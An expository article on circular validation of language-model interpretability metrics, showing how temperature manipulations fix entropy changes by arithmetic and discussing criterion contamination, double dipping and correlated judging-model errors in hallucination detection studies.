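# Circular validation of interpretability metrics by manipulations that set their values

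## What validating an internal metric means, and how it becomes circular

For each word it produces, a language model computes probabilities for all the words it could have produced, attention weights that set how much it draws on each earlier word, and long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An internal-state metric is a number that researchers calculate from these values, usually in the hope of detecting wrong answers. For example, *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to detect hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported) from how much the spread of a model's attention varies between its layers. Validating such a metric means showing that it carries the information its proponents want from it. A validation is circular when the supporting result follows from how the researchers set up the test,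 and would have appeared even if the metric were unrelated to errors.

### The temperature test

A hypothetical team wants to detect when a question-answering model is likely to be wrong, and chooses the entropy of the model's output as its metric. They run 500 questions at a softmax temperature of 1 and again at 2, and find that entropy rose on every question. They report, with a tiny p-value, that the metric responds to uncertainty as it should and is therefore validated, but they haven't checked whether any of the 500 answers was correct.

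Seeing what went wrong takes a few definitions. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Softmax temperature is the number T that divides the scores first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Entropy measures how spread out the resulting distribution is:

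$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the natural logarithm, so it measures entropy in nats. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.52 nats. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the entropy is 0.91 nats. The same token is most likely at both temperatures, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer. Entropy rises by nearly three quarters, but the answer is no more or less correct. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that entropy increases with temperature in general.

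*TokUR* (2025), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty token by token, includes an analysis similar to the constructed example. The experiment raised the temperature while a small Llama model answered mathematics problems, and one component of the uncertainty estimate rose notably while the other barely moved. But *TokUR* also measured the method's performance at each temperature, which the team in the constructed example did not do.

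The case depends on the team computing entropy from the probabilities after temperature is applied. Many systems don't return those probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the OpenAI interface and the serving software vLLM typically report probabilities from the raw logits, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. For a fixed piece of preceding text, changing the temperature would not change entropy computed from those probabilities, and that too would be a matter of arithmetic. Over a whole answer, the entropy can change, because a higher temperature leads the model to write different text. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) always computes entropy from the untempered probabilities, so the changes it reports come from the text the model wrote, and entropy could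 have risen or fallen.

### Attention weights, probes and AUROC

Models also use softmax in their attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns the tokens available to it weights that sum to 1, which set how much each token contributes to the head's output. The entropy of these weights is low when a few tokens get most of the weight and high when the weight is spread over many. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) averages this attention entropy over heads to compare safe with unsafe responses, and the attention dispersion metric is the standard deviation of such entropies across layers. A researcher can also add a temperature to the attention softmax, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that raising it increases attention entropy unless the weights are already equal. The team in the constructed example would therefore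 have had the same problem with attention entropy.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes can also use other internal quantities. For example, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) trains its probes on features of the attention weights. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

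Researchers often score a metric against correct answers using AUROC, the chance that the metric ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. If three right answers have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 1.1, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance. Doubling all five entropies would leave the score unchanged because AUROC depends only on the ranking, which is one reason a general rise in entropy is uninformative. The best entropy features in *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.0.

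### Validity and the criterion

Validity is the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure; *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies this definition from measurement theory to the testing of AI systems. The team's entropy reading is meant to measure reliability, meaning how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Psychologists often use "reliability" to mean the repeatability of a measurement. Entropy is repeatable, since the same logits always give the same value, but this doesn't help find errors.

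To check a metric's validity, one compares it with an outcome, called the criterion. Here the natural criterion is whether the model's answer matches an answer key. The key is independent because whoever wrote it did not use the metric or the model's probabilities, or change the temperature. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports the comparison that the team in the constructed example skipped. The researchers computed entropy over the options of multiple-choice questions, then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong. They expected lower entropy on the questions it got right, but the results could have shown otherwise.

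Psychologists who select people for jobs have long run studies of this form, which they call criterion-related validation. They compare test scores with job performance, as the team would compare entropy with correctness. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military checks its aptitude tests, gives a hypothetical example with 400 people. In it, 47 of the 100 people with low test scores perform unacceptably on the job, compared with 16 of the 200 with middling scores and 2 of the 100 with high scores. A similar table for entropy would give the share of wrong answers among low-, middle- and high-entropy responses. The temperature test can't produce this table because it doesn't record whether responses are correct.

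The National Research Council holds that what such a study implies depends first on whether the criterion is valid, and only secondarily on how strong the statistical relationship is. Validity comes first because a bad criterion can artificially produce a strong relationship.

### Criterion contamination

Suppose a supervisor learns that a worker got a top score on a reasoning test, and then rates how well that worker makes decisions. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a 2018 teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), uses this example to explain criterion contamination, which is influence on the criterion (here, the rating) from something other than the outcome it stands for. The test and the rating will then agree partly because the test score influenced the rating.

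Psychologists saw the danger early. *Criteria of Vocational Success*, a chapter in Bingham and Freyd's *Procedures in Employment Psychology* (1926), advises that raters should not know which tests the investigator plans to use, since otherwise they are apt to judge workers by their likely success in the tests. Finley (1975) counts a 1941 work by Bellows among the fundamental formulations of the "criterion problem", the difficulty of finding a measure of job success good enough to check a test against. *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) lists Bellows among the few who had by then dealt with these problems specifically. It classifies criterion bias into four kinds: omitting a relevant part of the outcome (deficiency), including something extraneous (contamination), having unequal scale units, and combining the criterion's parts with the wrong weights.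 The vocabulary was soon in routine use. An early-1950s literature review from the Army Research Institute, for example, lists among the advantages of ranking workers in order of merit that rankings are "reasonably uncontaminated" by the selection variables.

Contamination can also make a test look worse than it is. If supervisors mark people down for their appearance, and appearance is unrelated to test scores, the ratings get noisier and the test will tend to look less predictive. According to the National Research Council, the serious case is when the irrelevant influence correlates with the predictor. This happens when supervisors have seen the test scores, because the scores are then both the predictor and the irrelevant influence.

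### Three kinds of circularity

A validation can be circular because the researchers select and test on the same data, because the metric and the criterion come from the same source, or because a manipulation sets the metric's value.

Neuroscientists, who call the reuse of data "double dipping", have documented it best. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 studies published in five prestigious journals in 2008 that used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record brain activity. It found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that used the same data to choose what to test and then to test it, with no guarantee that the choice left the test unbiased. Another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these studies were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not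 rest on the distorted analysis and the distortion may be small.

The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can also be very large. In their demonstration, they used all the data to select responsive points in brain images, then tried to decode from those points which task a person was doing and what category of object the person saw. Accuracy was above 90% for both, but it was also above 90% when they ran the same analysis on random numbers. When they made the selection on separate data, accuracy fell to the chance level of 50% for the random numbers and for the task. Accuracy for object category fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so the original result reflected both a real effect and one produced by the selection.

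Validating an internal-state metric is circular if a researcher searches a thousand attention heads for the one whose entropy best separates right from wrong answers on 200 questions, then reports that head's AUROC on the same 200. Grouping the data can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, split the neurons by baseline activity, and then find that activity rose in the ones that started low. Noise alone can produce that pattern, and it could do the same in prompts sorted by baseline entropy.

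Using one source for both the metric and the criterion causes problems even when no data are used twice. Suppose a team wants to test whether entropy predicts wrong answers but has no answer key. It asks the model each question ten times and marks the answer wrong if the ten replies disagree. Entropy and disagreement are both high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, so they will correlate even in a model that is consistently and confidently mistaken. Testing new questions would only reproduce this correlation, which is a real finding about the model's consistency that the team has mislabelled as one about correctness.

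In the temperature test, the metric's formula determines the result, whatever the model has learned. Even a network with random weights would show entropy rising on all 500 questions. This is a different problem from the two above, because the team selected nothing and the test has no criterion to contaminate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call an analysis "completely circular" when the data have no effect on the result, and they regard this as less common in practice than distortion. In one of their simulations, double dipping produced a significant difference between two identical conditions in 20 of 100 runs, where a sound test at that threshold would produce about 5. The temperature test would give a positive result in all 100 runs.

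So a double-dipped or contaminated result could at least have come out otherwise. The selected brain points might have failed to decode anything, and the supervisor might have rated the top scorer badly. With the temperature test there was never such a possibility, and a line of probability theory gives the consequence. Let V be the hypothesis that the metric tracks errors and R the observation that entropy rose. R was certain whether or not V is true, so

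$$\frac{P(V \mid R)}{P(\text{not } V \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid V)}{P(R \mid \text{not } V)} \cdot \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} = \frac{1}{1} \cdot \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)}$$

The experiment doesn't change the odds that the metric is valid. Held-out data can fix double dipping, and a separately sourced criterion can fix contamination, but adding more questions won't fix the temperature test, so the team needs a different one.

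*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, the second of which present something already known as a discovery. Reporting that entropy rises with temperature fits the second description well. *Position* (2026) reports a related but milder problem in interpretability research, where papers offer a validation score that does not test the assumption their causal claim needs. Its main audit covers only ten deliberately chosen papers, so it can show that this happens but not how often.

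The team's experiment is still useful as a manipulation check, which tests whether an intervention changed what the experimenter intended to change. If entropy had stayed flat, the team would have learned that the temperature setting never reached the softmax or that their entropy code had a bug. Anyone about to run a proper validation at several temperatures would want to rule out these problems first.

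## Working out whether the manipulation fixes the metric

The team in the constructed example could have known its result before asking the model any questions. An audit of a validation study therefore starts by writing the metric as a function of whatever the experimenters changed, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the direction of the metric's change follows without any data. If it does, the metric's response is determined by construction, and support for the metric has to come from other evidence.

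In the temperature test, "everything else" is the list of logits. The model computes them from the text so far, before the temperature is applied, so for a fixed piece of text they are the same at T = 1 and T = 2. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* shows that raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives exactly the tempered probabilities. For the same text, the team could therefore have calculated every entropy at T = 2 from the probabilities it had saved at T = 1, without running the model again.

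### Deriving the rise in entropy

Let $\bar z = \sum_j p_j z_j$ be the average logit, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln p_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

and differentiating this with respect to T gives the change in each probability:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dT} = \frac{p_i(\bar z - z_i)}{T^2}$$

As the temperature rises, options with above-average logits lose probability and options with below-average logits gain it. The gains and losses cancel, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

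Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = -\sum_i \frac{dp_i}{dT}\ln p_i - \sum_i \frac{dp_i}{dT}$$

The second sum is zero, since the gains and losses cancel. In the first sum, substitute the expression for $\ln p_i$. Its last term is the same for every option, so it multiplies a sum of zero and drops out too. That leaves

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i z_i\frac{dp_i}{dT} = \frac{1}{T^3}\left(\sum_i p_i z_i^2 - \bar z^2\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

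where the variance, like the average, uses the probabilities at temperature T. A variance can't be negative. Softmax gives every option some probability, so the variance is zero only if all the logits are equal, and in every other case entropy rises. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves the same strict increase.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, give this derivation because their training method needs it. They train a reasoning model to imitate a higher-entropy version of itself. To build that version, they choose a target entropy and search for the temperature that produces it. The search works because, with the logits fixed, each attainable entropy corresponds to exactly one temperature, so setting the temperature also sets the entropy.

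### Other confidence scores

A team might switch from entropy to the probability of the top choice. The derivative above settles that case as well: the largest logit is never below the average, so the top probability falls as T rises unless all the logits are equal. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a formula that makes the fall visible:

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_j)/T}}$$

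Unless an option ties with the top one, its term in the sum grows with T.

The ratio of the two highest probabilities is simpler still, because the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}, \qquad \frac{d}{dT}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right) = -\frac{z_1-z_2}{T^2}\,e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

As the temperature $T$ rises, the ratio of the top two probabilities, $p_1/p_2$, shrinks towards 1 but never crosses it, so the order of the options doesn't change. If the top two are tied, the ratio stays at 1. The difference between the two probabilities also shrinks, because it equals $p_1$ times $1 - e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}$ and neither factor can increase.

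With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the numbers are as follows.

| T | Probabilities | Ratio of top two | Entropy (nats) | Slope dH/dT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 7.39 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.65 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

The first option is the top choice in every row, and the slope flattens as entropy approaches its maximum of ln 3 (1.10 nats).

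Other measures of spread mostly behave the same way. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* uses majorisation, which counts one distribution as more concentrated than another if, for every n, its n largest probabilities add up to at least as much. Raising the temperature always makes a distribution less concentrated, so any measure of spread that respects this ordering, such as the Rényi entropies, can't fall. Majorisation also covers top-k truncation, which keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities. Truncation never lowers any of those sums, so it can't raise entropy.

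Raising the temperature does not move every score in a single direction. With logits of 2, 1 and eight 0s, the probability of the second choice rises from 0.106 at T = 0.5 to 0.150 at T = 1, then falls to 0.133 at T = 2. The order of operations also matters. Suppose three attention heads give three tokens scores of (5, 4, 0), (4, 5, 0) and (4, 4, 5). Each head's entropy rises with temperature. But if a researcher averages the heads' weights before taking the entropy, the result falls from 1.10 nats at T = 0.1 to 1.05 at T = 1, because at the lower temperature each head puts nearly all its weight on a different token, which makes the average almost even. The attention dispersion metric, which is the standard deviation of attention entropy across layers, also changes direction. With the scores fixed and no ties for the highest, every entropy approaches zero at very low temperatures and the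 same maximum at very high ones, so the standard deviation approaches zero at both extremes and has to rise and fall between them.

If the direction in which a score changes with temperature depends on the logits, the result isn't known in advance, but it still doesn't support the score. The value at T = 2 follows from the probabilities at T = 1, so changing the temperature on fixed text gives no information about the model that the first measurement lacked.

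### Attention heads and untrained networks

The derivation doesn't depend on the logits being scores for words. It also applies to the scores an attention head assigns to earlier tokens, so the result holds for attention entropy when someone adds a temperature to the head and leaves those scores unchanged.

The algebra also doesn't depend on the model being trained, which is why entropy rises even in a network with random weights. When the algebra is too hard, a researcher can instead repeat the manipulation on an untrained copy with the same architecture and prompts. If the metric moves the same way there, the direction of the movement can't be evidence of anything the trained model has learned, including any sense of when it is wrong. If the metric moves only in the trained model, the response depends on something the model learned, but that may have nothing to do with errors.

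The size of the movement can mislead. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, derive an approximation that is accurate when the logits differ little compared with the temperature:

$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(z)}{2T^2}$$

Here n is the number of options and $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the ordinary variance, with every option weighted equally. Suppose an untrained network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and logits with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its entropy is about 10.815 nats at T = 1 and 10.819 at T = 2. This increase looks like no response at all next to a trained model's, and bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, would round it away because its values near 10.8 are about 0.06 apart. Researchers running this check should compute entropy at higher precision and count the inputs on which it rose.

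Temperature isn't the only manipulation that drives attention entropy. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention has to spread out as the input gets longer. If a head's scores all lie within a range of width δ, each of its n weights is at most $e^{\delta/T}/n$. Putting that into the entropy formula gives a floor:

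$$H \geq \ln n - \frac{\delta}{T}$$

The researchers fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and the range of scores averaged 5.69 across its heads. At T = 1, a head with that range has an attention entropy of at least 8.29 − 5.69 = 2.6 nats over the full 4,000 tokens, whatever the code is about. Each doubling of the length raises this minimum by another 0.69 nats, provided the range of scores stays the same. The argument is weaker than the one for temperature, because a single extra token that attracts most of the attention can lower the entropy. Still, anyone who finds higher attention entropy on long prompts than on short ones has to account for length before attributing the difference to uncertainty about harder material.

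### The ranking of inputs can still change

Temperature raises every input's entropy, but by different amounts, because the variance differs from input to input. An input that starts with lower entropy can therefore overtake another. This can change the AUROC, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked.

Suppose a model answers two questions with ten options each. For question A, one option has a logit of 3 and the other nine have 0. For question B, two options have logits of 5 and the other eight have −20. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy is about 0.15 nats for A and 0.69 for B. At a temperature of 1, A's entropy is 1.30, while B's is still near 0.69 because its top two options are equally likely at both temperatures and the other eight have negligible probability. The order flips at a temperature of about 0.74. If the model got A right and B wrong, entropy ranks the pair correctly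 at 0.5 and incorrectly at 1.

The ranking by top probability flips at a different temperature. A's top probability is 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.69 at T = 1, both above B's 0.50, and it doesn't drop below B's until about T = 1.37. Between T = 0.74 and T = 1.37, A is therefore the riskier answer by entropy and B is the riskier answer by top probability, though both scores come from the same logits.

Papamichalis and Ruane prove that no general rule prevents such reversals when there are three or more options. They compare logits of (0, 0, 1) with (0, 2, 2). As the temperature approaches 0, the first distribution puts all its probability on one option and its entropy goes to 0, while the second splits its probability equally between two options and its entropy goes to ln 2. At high temperatures the approximation above applies, and the first has the higher entropy because its logits vary less. The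 entropies are about 0.18 and 0.69 nats at T = 0.25, and 0.98 and 0.89 at T = 1. They extend the proof to larger vocabularies by giving the unused options logits so low that they barely affect the entropy. With only two options a reversal is impossible, because entropy at a given temperature depends only on the gap between the logits, and the input with the smaller gap has the higher entropy at every temperature.

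It is less clear how often temperature reorders inputs in real models. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* constructs an example in which one input's top probability falls from 0.576 at T = 1 to 0.411 at T = 3 while another's falls from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order. But it predicts that temperature will reorder very few inputs in practice, and two experiments fit that prediction. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) fitted a temperature to each of 24 training runs and compared the rankings of inputs before and after. The rank correlations were above 0.94 for entropy and above 0.97 for the top probability. (The paper also calls temperature scaling exactly order-preserving for single models. This is true of the options within one input, but the order of the inputs can change.) *Entropy Can Flow, or It Can Guide. Be Entropy.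 LEDFlow* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving model that uses entropy to decide which position to fill next. Computing that entropy at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 never changed the share of puzzles solved by more than 0.02. This is indirect evidence, because a model can fill positions in a different order and still solve the puzzle.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) provides a contrasting case. It measured how well softmax confidence separated right from wrong predictions in ten networks. At T = 1, the AUROC averaged 0.841, higher than a rival probe's. Rescaling the logits with a temperature removed 66% of that lead without retraining the networks or changing any predictions, so it must have changed the ranking of predictions by confidence enough to affect the AUROC.

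Even when the rank correlation over a whole dataset is high, inputs near a decision threshold can also swap ranks, and those swaps would affect a monitoring system. The effect of temperature on AUROC therefore has to be measured for the model in question. It helps an auditor to check whether a study reports AUROC, because the formula guarantees that average entropy will rise with temperature but doesn't determine the AUROC at each temperature. The AUROC is therefore a result that could have counted against the metric.

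### Full, partial and no determination

When the text is fixed, output temperature fully determines output entropy. Partial determination is more common in interpretability research, because researchers often intervene in the middle of a network and measure further along.

Suppose someone raises the softmax temperature in every attention head. The first layer computes its scores from the input tokens before any head has acted, so those scores stay the same and the layer's attention entropy must rise. But the first layer's output changes, and the second layer computes its scores from that output. The higher temperature flattens these new scores, but they may be sharper to begin with, and which effect is larger depends on the learned weights. These changes carry through to the model's output, so no formula gives the direction of the change in output entropy.

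*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* raised the attention temperature in a model and measured the effect on its output. The model was given questions and answers about fictitious authors, and GPT-4o sorted the answer tokens into factual ones and grammatical ones such as "is" and "the". Output entropy rose for both kinds, but the model's loss, meaning how improbable it found the true token, rose much more sharply for the factual tokens. The attention formula guarantees only that attention flattens, and only where the attention scores don't change. The rise in output entropy is an observation about this model, and a different network could have behaved differently. The gap in loss between factual and grammatical tokens is the result least determined by the formula, since the same temperature was applied to both. It is also the result that bears on the paper's claim that precise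 attention matters more for recalling facts than for grammar.

Manipulations at the far end leave the direction of the metric's change entirely open. Replacing a clear question with an ambiguous one is an example, because the definition of entropy doesn't determine whether output entropy will rise or fall. Whether a change is fixed in advance depends on both the manipulation and the metric, so the same manipulation can be harmless for one metric and circular for another. Lengthening a prompt leaves the direction of output entropy open but raises the floor of attention entropy. Steering a model along a probe's own direction changes that probe's reading by arithmetic if the probe is applied directly to the steered activations, but the effect on the model's answers has to be measured.

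At minimum, a test needs a manipulation that leaves open which way the metric will move. If entropy rises on ambiguous questions, the team has learned something about the model, but it still has to check whether the high-entropy answers are the wrong ones.

### Measuring before temperature is applied

Computing entropy from the untempered probabilities (the softmax at T = 1) solves the original problem for a fixed text, because those probabilities don't change with temperature. It is only a partial solution when the model samples its own answer, because the text then changes with temperature.

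*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* uses untempered entropy. It sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 solutions per problem at each temperature above 0. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, average entropy still rose with temperature. The researchers attribute this to sampling at higher temperatures picking improbable tokens more often, which raises the entropy of the whole sequence.

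That explanation is plausible, but it describes how this model behaves, and another model could do the opposite. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* constructs a model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost a coin flip (0.51 against 0.49), and after a 0 it is nearly certain (0.99 against 0.01). Lowering the temperature makes the model start with 1 more often, so the second token is more often a near coin flip. The average untempered entropy of the second token therefore falls as the temperature rises, from about 0.44 nats when the model samples at T = 0.1 to 0.38 at T = 1.

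In the same toy model, tempered entropy isn't fully determined either when measured over whole generated sequences. The total entropy over both tokens is 1.08 nats at T = 0.1, 1.05 at T = 0.5 and 1.07 at T = 1. At each position, given the preceding text, entropy rises with temperature as the derivation requires, but temperature also changes how often the model reaches each position. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* leaves open how much this matters in real language models.

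When researchers compare entropy across temperatures, an auditor needs to know whether they computed it before or after applying the temperature, and whether they scored the same text each time. If they scored the same text, arithmetic fixes the direction of any change, whether they computed entropy before or after. If the model wrote new text at each temperature, entropy could rise or fall, but the comparison is then between different answers, which may also differ in length and accuracy.

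## Choosing a criterion that is independent of the metric

The team in the constructed example still has to find out which of its 500 answers were wrong. It can compare the answers with an answer key, run automatic tests, pay people to grade them, wait to see what happens when someone relies on them, or ask another model to judge them. Each method makes mistakes and, as with the supervisors' ratings, the mistakes that correlate with the metric do the most harm.

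| Criterion | Cost | Usual errors | Possible link to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Low, once someone has written it | Wrong or outdated entries; correct answers in unexpected wording | The rule that matches answers to the key reacts to length or phrasing |
| Program tests | Low, but they suit only code, mathematics and similar tasks | Tests that miss bugs | The model under study wrote the tests |
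| Blinded human grading | High | Vague instructions, lapses, disagreements | Graders react to an answer's style or length |
| Later real-world outcome | Long delay | Other causes of success or failure | Staff re-check high-entropy answers and fix the errors before anyone records them |
| Judging model | Low | Verdicts that change with the prompt or the judge | The judge has the same false beliefs as the model |

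Program tests are the best choice where the task allows them. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) recommends code and mathematics problems because a fixed procedure can check the answer, with no threshold or prompt to tune. A judging model adds noise. In the paper's experiments, the standard deviation of a method's estimated AUROC reached 0.04 with a single judge, and averaging over four different judges roughly halved it.

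Free-text answers usually need a person or a model to grade them. It is easy to blind a human grader to the metric by showing only the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025), four people graded each of 450 answers this way, with instructions to accept paraphrases and ignore their own knowledge of the subject.

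Human grades aren't automatically valid, though. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries, to check judging models. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had models rate summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one didn't define "fluency" for its judge. Whether a short answer matches a key is a much narrower question than whether a summary is fluent, so it leaves less room for such differences between how people and models grade.

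### Shared text

A metric and its criterion can both draw on the same text. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found an extreme case in HaluEval, a popular benchmark for hallucination detection. They report that its prompts contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer, and that a score based only on the wording of those answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that reads activations could do equally well on this benchmark just by picking up how the prompt is worded.

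They then tested 22 detectors on six datasets. On the two where models wrote their own answers, the wording score and most of the detectors fell to chance. Two trained probes still reached about 0.91 on one of these datasets, HaluBench. But the HaluBench labels came from a judging model, so the probes may have learned some of the judge's habits as well as the difference between right and wrong answers. On RAGTruth, which human experts labelled, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The datasets also differ in their tasks, so the labels may not explain the gap.

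Psychologists have measured more directly how much shared text can add to a result. Several studies had asked people the questions on a depression scale, then had a language model predict their scores on it from their replies. One reported a correlation of 0.73. A study that used Facebook posts instead got 0.37, but it also used different people, a different scale and a different model, so nobody could say how much of the difference came from the overlap between the questions and the scale.

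Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, held those things constant. They interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one session. The first interview was a life history covering work, relationships, health and coping. The second was a diagnostic interview with ten yes-or-no questions about depression over the past two weeks, and the number of "yes" answers was the diagnostic score. Three language models then read one of the two transcripts and predicted which symptoms the person had. Li and colleagues call prediction from the diagnostic interview the "Mirror" condition, because the text mirrors the procedure that produced the score.

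Before the interviews, participants had also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms. This gave the researchers a second criterion that came from neither transcript. For this comparison, they also showed the models the questionnaire's items. The table lists the correlations between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | Diagnostic score, from the diagnostic interview | Diagnostic score, from the life history | PHQ-9, from the diagnostic interview | PHQ-9, from the life history |
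|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The first two columns alone wouldn't establish contamination, because the diagnostic interview covers every symptom and might simply contain more information about depression than a life history does. If so, it should also have predicted the questionnaire better, but for GPT-4 Turbo the lead of 0.33 disappeared when the questionnaire was the criterion. The diagnostic interview therefore added mostly information about the answers given in that interview. Li and colleagues conclude that a Mirror evaluation measures whether a model can act as a second scorer of the same interview, which is a matter of repeatability.

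With about 110 people, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.65, so the study can't rule out a modest remaining advantage for the diagnostic interview. The rank correlations do show one, of 0.06 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for LLaMA-3. On average, the participants were 20 years old and had fewer than two symptoms, so the pattern may differ among patients with severe depression.

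The questionnaire isn't a fully separate criterion either. It covers similar symptoms over the same two weeks as the diagnostic interview, and the same person supplied all the information. That overlap should have helped the interview, which makes the loss of its lead more convincing. But the study has no criterion from outside the participants' own reports. The life history also included questions about sleep and appetite, which are symptoms of depression, though dropping either symptom from the analysis changed the correlations very little.

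### Shared model

Suppose a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so its entropy on the question is low. If researchers ask the same model to grade the answer, it will probably mark the answer correct, and entropy's failure will be counted as a success. An entropy metric misses confident mistakes, and grading by the same model removes them from the data. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model to both answer and grade could inflate a method's score in this way.

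Switching to another model adds less independence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging models overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was larger when judge and model came from the same company or family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one automated grader of a different kind.

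Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two reasons that a pair of graders can accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would. Replacing one grader with a less similar one, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, lowers that share to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one grader's error rate lowers it to 2.9%.

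Those two correlations are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them by using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using a different family didn't help. A team that has to use a judge should therefore look first for an accurate one.

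The judge should also have a reference answer. A judge that compares "Sydney" with "Canberra" doesn't need to know the capital of Australia, so the model's false beliefs are less likely to reappear in the grade.

### Shared formula

Sometimes the metric's own formula produces the labels. MIND, one of the detectors in *PARALLAX*, is a classifier trained on answers that are labelled as hallucinations if their entropy exceeds a threshold. A high score on more labels of this kind would show only that the classifier had learned to predict which answers have high entropy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead tested it against the datasets' own labels, and it performed near chance on freely written answers.

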